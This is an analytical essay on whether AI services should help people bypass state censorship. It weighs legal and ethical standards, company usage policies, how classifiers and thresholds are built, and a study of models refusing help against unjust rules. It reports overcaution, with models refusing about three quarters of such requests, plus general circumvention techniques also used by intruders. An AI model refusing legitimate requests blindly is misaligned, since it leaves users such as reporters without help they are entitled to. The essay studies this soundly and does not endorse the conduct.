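For Joseph Raz, an authority is normally legitimate over people if following its directives helps them act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. Most people can't test medicines, so a competent drug regulator may have authority over what they take. The condition applies person by person and subject by subject, so a government can have authority over medicines and none over newspapers. A censor will find the condition especially hard to meet with adults, because readers who can't see the forbidden material can't check whether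 the censor's judgement is better than theirs. The case is less clear for a fifteen-year-old facing an age check.

John Rawls expected more obedience, arguing in *A Theory of Justice* that people in a nearly just society should normally comply even with unjust laws, as long as the injustice stays within certain limits and the same groups do not always bear it. This gives people in a working democracy, but not people under a dictatorship, a reason to comply with a clumsy access law. Rawls also described civil disobedience as a public act addressed to the majority's sense of justice. Secretly reading a banned newspaper through a proxy is closer to what he called conscientious evasion.

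A. John Simmons concluded that none of the usual grounds for a general duty to obey the law, including consent, fair play and gratitude, binds most citizens of existing states. On his account, people still have ordinary moral duties, so fraud is wrong because of what it does to the victim, whether or not a statute forbids it.

The arguments in this literature that could defend the reporter also defend much else. If Simmons is right, a British adult has no general duty to obey British access laws either. Rawls offers the contrast between democracies and dictatorships that many people want here, but using it requires deciding which societies are nearly just.

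Pattison and colleagues give several reasons a rule may not deserve obedience: the authority may lack standing, the rule itself may be indefensible, officials may apply it unfairly, or the person may have a compelling reason for an exception. China's rule on foreign connections is open to at least the third objection, because the authorities choose so arbitrarily whom to punish. The researchers tested only injustices that a moderate observer would recognise at once, and found that models still declined to help in about three quarters of cases. They call this blind refusal, because it disregards whether the rule deserves obedience.

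Even if the reporter has no duty to obey a rule, it does not follow that anyone else, including an AI service, should help break it. The helper also needs a reason, such as the importance of the information or the lack of other sources, and has to consider what other effects the help could have.

#### Who applies the test

The most serious objection to the human-rights standard is that an American company will usually be the one applying it. Kaye wanted an independent court or tribunal to supervise restrictions. A company is a poor substitute, since it may lose a large market if it finds that a government's rule fails the standard. It may also rely on American assumptions. Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, and the United States entered a reservation to that article to protect its free-speech law. An American lawyer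 and a German lawyer could apply the same treaty to a German block on hate speech and reach opposite conclusions. The State Department's planned portal for Europeans shows that this disagreement now affects US policy.

Defenders reply that obeying the local censor is also a decision about whose rules count, and that a decision made under a published test is at least open to criticism. The company can also draw on the many cases that UN bodies and regional courts have decided. When the Oversight Board sorted countries into restrictive and permissive ones for its study, it relied on UN documents and Freedom House ratings. This meant it didn't have to rank governments on its own opinion, although Freedom House is also an American organisation.

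I find no way in which this reply fully removes the objection for contested laws.

The reply works for the reporter in China, because the institutions that might apply the test would probably all agree about that case. It is much weaker for age limits and hate speech, because courts in democracies disagree about them.

### Judge the effect on third parties

A company could judge an act by what it does to other people, which would avoid ranking governments or their laws. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. An AI service that followed this principle would refuse to help someone break into a company's server, because the owner would lose control of it. It would help someone read a blocked newspaper through a rented server, because the newspaper wants readers, the server's owner has agreed to carry the traffic, and the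 act thwarts only the party that imposed the block.

This standard distinguishes the two acts by whether anyone has been robbed, exposed or locked out, even if a country criminalises both under one cybercrime law, as China's draft might. It also gives the same answer in every country, so a user's apparent location doesn't matter.

Parts of OpenAI's rules fit this view. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". The examples are whistleblowing and vigilantism, so the clause mainly stops a model from reporting or punishing people and does not by itself require the model to help. Another passage goes further, saying that models should assume good intent and never refuse unless their rules require it. One of its examples is a request for a tobacco company's business plan.

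OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The October 2026 version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Accounting for consequences fits a standard based on effects. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new text also puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of the top-level rules, a change he thinks is bad. These standards can conflict in the reporter's case, because helping may have good foreseeable consequences even if the applicable law forbids it.

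Unlike hacking, reading a blocked page usually harms no third party, but it can, depending on what is on the page. People who view images of child abuse harm the children in them, and copyright owners lose money when people get around a block on a pirate site. Governments also claim that forbidden material endangers public order, which would make the whole population a third party. Someone who judges harm by its effects can ask for evidence of that danger, but can't dismiss the claim on principle.

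Harm to the user is separate from harm to others. A reporter who relies on a badly disguised proxy may go to prison even if no one else is harmed. Mill would let an informed adult take that risk, so the service has a duty to warn about detection and penalties. He excluded children from his principle, so it does not settle how the service should treat the teenager.

The hardest problem is dual use, because the service can't see the user's purpose. A program that hides a newspaper from a firewall can also help a thief move files out of a company's network without its security staff noticing. Kaye drew a comparison with the telephone, which people use both to report crimes and to plan them. OpenAI concedes that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", but a standard that depends on consequences seems to require that knowledge.

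The usual way out is to judge the answer by its effects across everyone who sends the message. Let *p* be the share of askers who intend harm, *b* the benefit to each honest asker, *h* the damage from a successful harmful act, and *u* the amount by which the answer raises a harmful asker's chance of success. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *u* × *h*

Suppose that 2% of askers are fraudsters and that the answer raises their chance of success by only five percentage points, because they could otherwise buy a commercial VPN. Refusing then makes sense only if one fraud does more than 980 times as much damage as one honest asker gains. If the fraudsters could not succeed without the answer, so that *u* is 1, the figure falls to 49. These numbers are invented, but they show why the availability of alternatives matters as much as the share of bad users. The standard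 need not be lax, because for instructions that could help cause a pandemic, *h* is so large that refusal can be right even if almost everyone asking is honest.

A service can narrow the problem further by waiting to refuse until a request involves an identifiable victim. It can give the reporter general instructions for a proxy and still refuse a user who follows up by asking how to defeat a particular bank's fraud checks. This won't catch a fraudster who needs only the proxy.

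Censors may also ask an AI service for help with circumvention. Chinese censors collected the addresses that Tor handed out and blocked them, so an AI service that gave working private addresses to anyone who asked could harm the people already using them. Explaining how a tool disguises its traffic is less risky, though censors can learn from that too.

### The proxy request under each standard

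The table puts the five people from the earlier example in particular countries and assumes that the service knows who they are.

| | Local law | Human rights law | Effect on third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporter in China** who wants blocked news | Refuse and name the law | Help | Help and warn about detection |
| **Student in China** who wants a blocked game | Refuse and name the law | Probably help, since the same blanket rule applies | Help |
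| **Teenager in Britain** avoiding an age check | Help; the site carries the duty | Unclear; protecting children is a legitimate aim | Unclear; Mill's principle covers adults |
| **Office worker in Britain** avoiding a company filter | Leave it to the employer | Little guidance; the Covenant binds states | Be cautious; the employer owns the network |
| **Fraudster** hiding from a bank | Refuse | Refuse, to protect the rights of others | Refuse |

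Local law is the strictest standard for the reporter and the most permissive for the British teenager. A company that adopted it out of caution would end up explaining to a child how to avoid an age check, unless it added a separate rule for minors. It would also treat the reporter differently if they moved to Moscow, where local law permits the proxy but may forbid the explanation.

Under all three standards, the fraudster's use counts as harm, but the service can't tell who the fraudster is from the message alone, because all five people send the same one. Under local law, it can sort them only by country, so it would refuse the reporter in China and help a fraudster in Britain, where proxies are legal. Under the human-rights standard, it would sort them by the quality of their country's law and would still help the British fraudster. If it judges by effects, it gives everyone the same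 answer unless someone reveals a harmful purpose. Demanding proof of identity would put the reporter at risk if the records leaked.

### Where the disagreement turns on facts

Part of this dispute is about values, and no experiment will settle whether a company should defer to an unjust law. Other parts depend on facts, starting with the written rules and filters. A company that bans "illegal" uses without naming a country may have adopted local law unintentionally. Models may also respond to requests for help differently than the rules prescribe, and the reporter is affected by how the model actually responds.

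The defence of local law also assumes that a state's restrictions affect only people within its borders, so it fails if models also apply them to users elsewhere. Anyone who judges by effects needs to find out who uses circumvention tools and how much harm they do with them, since those determine *p* and *h*. Finally, much of the appeal of local law is the hope that a company can serve many countries without taking sides. We can check the record of companies that faced conflicting laws to see whether any has managed it.

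## What the written rules say and how they become filters

To turn a published policy into a filter, a company first breaks it into a list of harm categories with definitions. People or other AI models then sort thousands of example requests into those categories, and a classifier learns to imitate the sorting. The classifier scores each new request, and the service blocks the request if its score passes a threshold the company has chosen. A rule's meaning can change at any of these steps, and outsiders can read little beyond the policy itself for the large American services.

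### What Anthropic forbids its users

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in its November 2026 text, does not mention getting round state censorship. The clauses that come closest are scattered through the document. Users may not

- violate "applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction",
- "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization",
- "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", or
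- bypass security controls, including "monitoring tools", without authorization.

The legal clause comes close to the local-law standard, but it doesn't make clear whose law counts. Anthropic uses "users" for everyone who submits anything to its models, including developers who build apps on Claude and the people who use those apps. If a German company runs a news app on Claude and someone in Shanghai asks it about proxies, "your jurisdiction" could be Germany or China. The reference to local law is probably deliberate, because Anthropic sets local law aside in another rule, which defines a child as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction".

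The clause on censorship restricts governments and their contractors, so a ministry may not use Claude to pick out articles for deletion. Another clause forbids tracking people's online activity without their consent, which would rule out helping the Chinese institutions that want to identify by name each user who circumvents censorship. But neither clause entitles a censored reader to Claude's help. If Claude refuses to explain a proxy to the reporter, it has not identified any content for a censor, so Anthropic could refuse to help either of them without breaking its own policy.

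The clause on guardrails appears among the rules against fraud, next to those on pyramid schemes and fake documents. "Platforms or services" most naturally means businesses such as shops and social networks. A national firewall is neither a platform nor a service in this sense, but a website's age check is a guardrail by any ordinary reading.

Applied to the five people who want a proxy, the clauses give these results:

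- The reporter in China breaks the legal clause, because connecting abroad without an approved channel is an offence there.
- The student in China breaks it too, and may also break the guardrails clause if the game's publisher forbids players to hide their location.
- The teenager in Britain breaks no law, since the duty to check ages falls on the site. But getting round the check is what the guardrails clause forbids.
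- The office worker in Britain probably breaks the clause on security controls, if the employer's web filter counts as one.
- The fraudster breaks the rules on law, fraud and guardrails.

Taken literally, the policy forbids all five uses. If the reporter moved to Moscow, where using a proxy is legal, none of these clauses would clearly apply, though a separate rule against using Claude from unsupported countries might. A Russian who used Claude to draft a public guide to proxies would break the legal clause, because Russia forbids publishing such guides.

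A lawyer for the Chinese government could go further and argue that the Great Firewall is a monitoring tool, which nobody has authorized the reporter to bypass. But that clause appears under a heading about compromising computer systems, which suggests a narrower meaning that would not cover a proxy, since a proxy leaves the firewall working as before.

Anthropic may not intend the literal reading. It describes the policy's purpose as preventing "real-world harm", and a reporter reading a newspaper causes little such harm. The policy also binds users and does not instruct the model. A separate constitution covers Claude's conduct, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules. Anthropic also warns that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so the filter can block requests that the policy allows.

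### What OpenAI and Google forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "illicit activities, goods, or services" without naming a country whose law defines "illicit". The word is also looser than "illegal", since people use it for things that are merely disapproved of. A Chinese official and a Californian judge could both accept the rule but disagree about whether it forbids a proxy used to get around censorship.

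OpenAI has no clause about helping governments censor. The nearest one forbids using its services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights", which describes censorship fairly well. Law enforcement and intelligence uses also need OpenAI's approval. Like Anthropic's censorship clause, these rules limit what a government may do with the service but leave open whether the service should help people whom that government blocks.

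OpenAI bans promoting or facilitating "age restricted goods and services to minors". Explaining to the teenager how to get past an age check could count as facilitating, depending on what the site offers. Anthropic's rule about other companies' guardrails also covers the teenager, and it would still apply to a British adult who disliked giving a site proof of age. OpenAI's rule would not apply to that adult because it concerns minors.

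The latest revision, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists changes on training rival models, protecting teenagers, national security work and companies that resell access, but none on circumvention.

Google's December 2024 *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids facilitating illegal activities or violations of law, again without specifying whose law applies. Its example is instructions for obtaining illegal or regulated goods. Google can make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, and it decides when they apply. A reporter could appeal to these exceptions, which come closer to judging a use by its effects than anything in the other two policies.

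All three companies use the word "circumvent" or "circumvention", nearly always for getting round a barrier a company has built. Anthropic applies it to account bans and to its own and other platforms' guardrails, OpenAI to its safeguards, and Google to abuse protections and safety filters. The only state barrier in Anthropic's text is licensing and export control for weapons. In these documents, then, circumvention means wrongly evading a legitimate control. Someone preparing training examples from these texts without further guidance would have little reason to think the word can also describe getting past censorship to read the news.

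### How OpenAI's instructions to its models changed

OpenAI's Model Spec has changed how it treats illegality. Under the May 2024 draft, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". Explaining a proxy to someone in China could well count as facilitating. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay on that draft, objected that American law generally protects explaining how to do something illegal, so a rule to "comply with applicable laws" does not by itself require a refusal.

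The 2025 version dropped the words about promoting and facilitating illegal activity and kept only the ban on engaging in it. Mowshowitz discusses this change in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It matters for the reporter because a model that explains how to set up a proxy facilitates something China forbids, but does not itself connect to a foreign network without permission.

The distinction weakens when the model works as an agent. A user in Shanghai can ask an agent to rent the server, install the software and test the connection from the user's own computer. The model then does most or all of the forbidden act, and the narrower rule might require it to stop. Two users who want the same proxy could get different treatment because one asked for instructions and the other asked the agent to set it up.

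OpenAI updated the Spec again in August 2026, mainly its guidance on teenagers and on handling false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version dates from 29 October. Mowshowitz found its ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, apart from added emphasis on "applicable laws". "Applicable" raises the same difficulty as "your jurisdiction", since the laws could be those that apply to OpenAI, to the user, or to both.

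Mowshowitz also found that the Spec's red lines, a short list of commitments by the company, had not changed, so two promises in the October 2025 text still matter. OpenAI (2025) promised that adapting a model to a place would never override anything in the Spec above its weakest level of guidance, "except as it relates to legal compliance". It also promised to be transparent with users when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially where fundamental human rights are at stake.

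Together these promises let OpenAI adapt ChatGPT to comply with a censorship law as long as it tells people. The Oversight Board similarly asks AI companies to keep a restriction to one country and disclose it. The promises cover OpenAI's own consumer products, but developers who build on its models are only encouraged to follow them, so users of third-party apps may not be told about a local restriction.

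The October 2026 version adds a section on using context. Newsroom America reports that the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a person intends. This could help with the proxy request, because the model could distinguish a user who had been drafting news articles from one who asked last week about bank logins. It also gives an advantage to people with a long history on the service. Someone who opens a new account for safety, as a careful reporter might, starts with no context.

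These public texts are not enough to predict how an OpenAI model will treat circumvention. OpenAI states that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, so the company may well have an unpublished rule on proxies. It also says that models depart from the Spec because training can lag behind a new version, rare situations may not appear in training, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models adhere to their developers' specifications, reports significant gaps between the specifications and the models' behavior.

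### How a category becomes a label

Staff then turn the policy into categories. Companies rarely publish these, but some lists are public. One of the most widely used comes with Llama Guard, a family of open classifiers from Meta. Its 14 categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters.

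Circumvention is not on the list. The proxy request could only fall under non-violent crimes, whose examples include fraud, drug offences and hacking. It fits there only if using a proxy is a crime, which depends on the country, and the category does not name one. Labellers therefore have to assume a country, usually without noticing. A labeller in Warsaw who followed the definition would see a routine question about privacy software, while one in Beijing who followed it and knew the regulations might mark the request as illegal.

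The label is only a category number, or a yes or no, so it doesn't show which country's law the labeller had in mind. The classifier learns to treat requests of a certain kind as harmful and applies this to users everywhere.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) describe the whole process unusually openly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built a dataset that trains models to refuse harmful requests in 12 European languages. Classifiers supplied the labels, so the dataset shows how one kind of safety filter, the classifier, shapes another, the trained refusal.

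The team used the 14 Llama Guard categories and called them "crime categories", although several, such as specialised advice and sexual content, are mostly legal in Europe. For each category, they specified criminal activities and a writing style, and had a language model invent matching requests. The first examples were in Polish and were based on a Polish list of criminal activities. The team then machine-translated them into the other languages, including Portuguese and Latvian.

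They generated more than 100,000 requests per language and compared the labels that three AI models gave them. The labels agreed more than 90% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but the requests had been designed to be harmful, so most of them would get the same label anyway. Two labellers who each marked 95% of requests as unsafe at random would agree about 90.5% of the time:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

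The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. The researchers calculated it and found noticeable discrepancies between two of the models, Llama Guard and PolyGuard. They kept only requests that both marked unsafe. This sensibly guards against one model's errors, but not against a bias the two share. If both had learned from online text that hiding traffic is suspicious, both would mark the proxy request unsafe and it would stay in the data.

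The dataset treats a refusal as the correct answer to every remaining request. Human reviewers checked 1,200 samples and found that every answer was a safe and valid refusal. This finding is about the quality of the answers and would hold even if some of the requests deserved help.

The team started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model whose ability to refuse had been removed. It gave harmful answers to 59% of the test requests on average before training, and to under 4% after training on all 12 languages. But the test requests came from the same process as the training data, and the graders were the same three AI models that had supplied or compared the labels. The test therefore cannot detect mistakes those models make about what counts as harmful.

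If someone had entered "bypassing internet censorship" as an activity under non-violent crimes, the process would have produced requests for it in 12 languages, each paired with a refusal. The model would then have learned to decline such requests even in countries where circumvention tools are legal. I know of no evidence that this happened here, but nothing in the method would have prevented it, because it has no step for checking where an activity is a crime.

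Dataset builders can deal with this. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite an earlier multilingual dataset, by Aakanksha and others, that separates "global" from "local" harms. That is a useful start, but a language is a poor guide to a jurisdiction. Portuguese is spoken in both Brazil and Portugal, and a Chinese speaker may live in Shanghai, Taipei or Vancouver. A company could also add a category for circumvention with an instruction to allow it. Llama Guard receives its list of categories with each request, so a developer can edit the list without retraining the classifier, though it may follow an unfamiliar category less reliably.

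### Lists drawn up by or for governments

Chinese lists are more explicit about politics, though not necessarily about proxies. In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued TC260-003, a technical document that sets security requirements for generative AI services. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power or damaging the national image, and ends with anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. That last item would include circumvention, which has no separate entry. The document applies to services offered to the public in China, so "prohibited" means prohibited under Chinese law.

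TC260-003 also bars developers from training models on information that Chinese cybersecurity rules require networks to block. It requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. American companies do not publish a numerical standard of this kind. A national standard that builds on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025.

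Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, an open classifier released in September 2025, has categories for "politically sensitive topics" and non-violent illegal acts. Despite its broad name, the political category concerns deliberately false information about governments, historical events or public figures, so a request for a proxy would not fit. The request would again have to fall under non-violent illegal acts, a category that resembles Meta's and also doesn't name a country whose law applies. A developer in Brazil could use either classifier without learning which country's criminal law the people who produced its training examples had in mind.

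Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to reasonable disagreement. A company can treat controversial requests as safe in one product and unsafe in another. Circumvention would fit the middle label, but whether Qwen3Guard labels it that way depends on the training data.

Researchers have also combined several governments' rules into single lists. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists 314 detailed risk categories drawn from 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. Some categories, such as subverting state power and inciting unlawful demonstrations, come from Chinese rules. The list is a valuable record of what governments and companies prohibit, but when it is used to test safety, a model that helps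 someone organise a banned protest scores worse than one that refuses. A developer who wants a high score in every category would end up following the strictest government's rules on each subject.

Listing every country's rules separately would require someone to track some 190 legal systems and decide what to do about laws like the Emirati one, under which the legality of a VPN depends on its purpose. General words such as "illegal" at least allow a model to use judgement. They work well for murder and fraud, which nearly every country forbids, but badly for proxies, whose legality varies by country.

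### Why a disguised proxy resembles an intrusion

A filter can also block the proxy request for reasons unrelated to censorship, because hackers use some of the same techniques. An intruder in a company's network, like the reporter, wants their traffic to look ordinary.

Security teams worldwide use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists renting virtual private servers, passing traffic through a chain of proxies, domain fronting, and tunnelling, which means wrapping one kind of connection inside another. All four are also standard in censorship circumvention. In 2017 the security company FireEye reported that APT29, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, had kept access to its victims' networks by combining Tor with domain fronting, a combination that Tor also offered to people in China.

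The two uses differ in whether the owners of the machines have agreed. An experienced analyst would therefore look for signs of a victim, such as questions about surviving a restart unnoticed or disabling antivirus software. The proxy request has no such signs. It includes a rented server, a proxy and a wish to escape detection, but both uses share these features. Even the phrase "my network" is ambiguous, since it could mean a home connection in Shanghai or a hospital's internal system.

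Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two groups of activity that its classifiers block by default. "Prohibited" activities, such as ransomware and bulk data theft, have almost no legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" activities, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools, also have defensive uses. Proxies and circumvention do not appear in either group, so it is unclear whether the request belongs in one. A well-trained classifier might let it through as ordinary networking, but one trained mainly on attacks might mistake a disguised tunnel for a way of smuggling data out.

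A mistake of the second kind would be hard for the reporter to correct. Anthropic offers approved users looser limits for dual-use work, but the scheme is for cybersecurity professionals with a defensive purpose, which does not include reading the news.

The argument for filtering broadly is that wrongly helping someone can do more damage than wrongly refusing. A hidden tunnel out of a hospital's network can carry every patient's records, while a reporter who gets no help from a chatbot may still find an app such as Psiphon. This argument is reasonable where such apps work, but weaker in China and Russia, where the state blocks the well-known ones and a private server is the fallback.

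### What the threshold does

Someone has to choose the score at which the service blocks a request. Suppose that the score is an accurate estimate of the probability *p* that a request is harmful. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful request and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

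A false positive is a permitted request that the filter blocks. If the company considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false positive, it should block every request with more than a 5% probability of being misuse. If it considers the two equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Choosing *F*, the weight given to a false positive, therefore involves judging how much a block harms someone like the reporter. A company that assumes the typical blocked user is a hobbyist who will try again tomorrow will set *F* low. *F* should be much higher for someone with no other way to reach the news, but companies usually apply one threshold to everybody.

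The problem is worse when the harm is rare. In an invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests about proxies. Of these, 1,000 are malicious, 10,000 are from people trying to get round state censorship, and 89,000 have other purposes, such as running office networks or web development. The filter flags 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of those with other purposes. It also flags 20% of the circumvention requests, because they look somewhat like attacks.

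| Kind of request | Requests | Share flagged | Flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 12% |
| Circumvention | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 27% |
| Other | 89,000 | 5% | 4,450 | 61% |
| Total | 100,000 | 7.35% | 7,350 | 100% |

Circumvention makes up 10% of the requests but 27% of the flags. For every malicious request the filter stops, it stops more than two from people trying to read blocked sites. This can happen without anyone deciding that circumvention is harmful, because its technical resemblance to malicious requests raises the chance of a flag from 5% to 20%.

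The same numbers give different error rates depending on whether circumvention counts as harm. A company that considers circumvention legitimate would conclude that its filter catches 90% of harmful requests and that 12% of its flags are correct. A company that applied Chinese law would also count the 2,000 circumvention flags as correct, which raises the share of correct flags to 39%, but it would find that the filter misses 8,100 of 11,000 harmful requests, or 74%. An error rate therefore means little unless the company says whose definition of harm it used.

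If the company added many examples of harmless circumvention requests to the training data, and the flag rate for such requests fell to the ordinary 5%, 1,500 of the wrongly blocked people would get an answer. Some attackers would probably get one too, since they can copy the wording of the harmless examples. How many would depends on how often requests contain real clues to their purpose, which the invented figures don't cover.

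No one outside the companies can put real figures in the table. Anthropic acknowledges that even approved users may have legitimate work blocked, but it does not give a rate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published how their labellers should treat circumvention requests, what thresholds they use, or how often their classifiers flag these requests.

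## What models do when asked to help get round a rule

Outsiders can't see the companies' thresholds, but they can send requests to the models and count the refusals. The largest such study on getting round rules, *Blind Refusal*, covers everything from national laws to housing association bylaws and found that models usually decline. Nobody has published a comparable count for censorship circumvention alone, but commercial models have helped some researchers build circumvention tools.

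### How the study tested refusals

Most earlier tests of over-cautious models used harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Pattison and colleagues instead wanted to measure refusals of requests that do involve breaking a rule, but one that no longer deserves to be obeyed. They call such a rule "defeated", and also use the term for a sound rule that someone has a compelling reason to break.

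The proxy request is harmless but sounds dangerous when it comes from a reporter in Britain. If the reporter is in China, it is a request to break a rule, and whether a model is wrong to refuse depends on the rule.

The researchers crossed four families of reasons for disregarding a rule with 19 kinds of authority, including governments, schools, employers, landlords and online platforms. A fifth family, used as a control, contained rules that deserve obedience. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview then wrote the cases as informal requests of 50 to 200 words. Each user had to ask for help doing what the rule forbade. In earlier versions of the dataset, many users asked for help with a complaint or a legal challenge, which a model can give without taking a position on the rule.

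The final set has 1,290 cases, 209 with sound rules and 1,081 with defeated ones. Three automated checks examined each case:

- The first rejected cases that were implausible or lacked the facts needed to judge the rule. It also rejected those in which the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse.
- The second rejected cases in which a politically moderate observer would not see the injustice at once.
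- The third rejected nothing. It marked a case as dual use if a helpful answer would need independently dangerous knowledge, for example of weapons, fraud or cybersecurity.

Two people also reviewed 200 of the finished cases, and each passed 98% of them.

The researchers sent the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families: Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 sorted the answers into three types without being told which model had written them. An answer "helps" if it gives concrete steps the user could follow. A "hard refusal" declines with little discussion. A "deflection" offers sympathy, alternatives or general information but leaves the user unable to do what they asked.

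Two human reviewers checked 200 of these judgements and agreed with the judge almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.89 and 0.93). The judge came from the same family as some of the models it assessed, but a preliminary run with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge gave similar results.

The study counts deflections as refusals. If a model tells the reporter what a VPN is and suggests contacting a press-freedom group, it has refused by this count, although the reporter may have learned something useful.

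### How often the models helped

| Cases | Share of answers that helped |
|---|---|
| Sound rule | 4.2% |
| Defeated rule, all cases | 24.6% |
| – the authority is illegitimate | 32.9% |
| – the user has a justified exception | 22.7% |
| – no dangerous knowledge needed | 40.4% |
| – dual use | about 13% |

The models distinguished good rules from bad ones, since they helped about six times as often when the rule was defeated. But they still declined three-quarters of the requests involving defeated rules. They did best when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate. Pattison and colleagues suggest that claims about who made a rule may be easier for models to judge than claims about its content or application.

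Other dangers in the requests may explain some of the refusals, but not all of them. The third check marked 57.4% of the defeated-rule cases as dual use, and in the remaining cases the models still refused 59.6% of the time.

The last figure in the table follows from the others. If *d* is the share of dual-use requests that got help, then

0.574 × *d* + 0.426 × 40.4% = 24.6%, so *d* ≈ 13%

This row is probably the most relevant to the proxy request. The check counts cybersecurity as dangerous knowledge, and a request for a server that the network "cannot recognise" could easily fall into that category. The researchers acknowledge that the check may flag too many cases and that cybersecurity is one of the main causes.

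Models differed widely in how often they helped. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of defeated-rule requests, and letting the model reason before answering made little difference (9.7% with reasoning, 9.9% without). Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of defeated-rule requests, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade sound rules.

Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 is more permissive but not more discriminating, though the second point depends on the measure. The rates at which it helped people get round defeated rules and other rules differ by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average of about 20. As a ratio, though, it helped only 1.7 times as often when the rule was defeated, compared with six times for the models together. Grok 4 would have been the most likely to help both a reporter facing a censor and someone trying to evade a safety rule.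 The researchers rate Gemini and Claude as the best performers but say that no model helped often against bad rules and rarely against good ones.

### Whether the refusals were blind

The judge found that models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 56.5% of their refusals in defeated-rule cases, so those refusals were not blind by the study's own definition. Pattison and colleagues take this as evidence that models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but don't act on the result.

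The 56.5% figure is less certain than the help rates because the human reviewers agreed only moderately with the judge on this question (kappa of 0.51 and 0.59). The judge tended to mark such discussion as present where the reviewers did not, so the true share is probably lower, and more of the refusals may have been blind.

The judge also recorded whether a refusal cited a harm other than breaking the rule, such as physical danger or legal exposure from the method. It found one in about 70% of the answers that did not help. By the judge's count, at most about 30% of refusals were therefore blind in the strictest sense, meaning that they neither discussed the rule nor cited a separate harm. That is less than a quarter of all defeated-rule requests. The researchers think the judge found harms too often, so this figure may also be too low.

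The distinction matters for the reporter. A model that refuses because of the risk of arrest is responding to a real danger, though it could have helped and added a warning.

### What the study can say about censorship

The paper opens with a journalist working under authoritarian censorship who asks two chatbots, in identical words, for help evading a rule. One gives useful advice and the other refuses. The example shows that whether a journalist gets help can depend on which chatbot they use, but it is a single case chosen as an illustration.

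There are probably others. Two of the definitions that guided the case-writing model use censorship as their example. In one, a journalist wants to get round censorship laws passed by an elected government during a political crisis. In the other, a citizen of a theocracy wants to go online despite a blanket ban.

The paper doesn't report how many cases concern censorship, but its table of authorities suggests a rough upper limit. Of the 134 cases involving national governments, 24 have sound rules. The other 110 make up about a tenth of the defeated-rule cases. The real number of censorship cases is probably much smaller, since the paper's examples of typical national rules are traffic law, taxes and conscription. School and workplace web filters could add a few.

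Even with a count, the family results would be hard to apply to censorship. Under the instructions, an elected government that passes a bad law is not an illegitimate authority, and such cases belong under defective content. Yet the journalist facing censorship by an elected government appears under illegitimate authority. Censorship cases could therefore be in either family, so the 32.9% help rate may not be the right comparison for all of them.

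Several other features limit what the study can show about the proxy request. The second check admitted only obvious injustices, so it would probably have excluded the case of the teenager avoiding an age check, about which reasonable people disagree. The researchers didn't deliberately vary language, and they didn't design the study to separate classifiers from trained refusals. They reached every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and judged the replies.

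Several of the tested models are also out of date, replaced by newer ones including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, but it may not refuse fewer requests for help breaking a rule.

Pattison and colleagues also worry about a longer-term effect. People have traditionally learned to cope with bad rules from public forums, where answers build up into a shared archive. If they ask chatbots instead and the chatbots refuse, the archive stops growing. This would matter most where the state already blocks tutorials, as China does, because few other public sources are left.

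### A model that found holes in state filters

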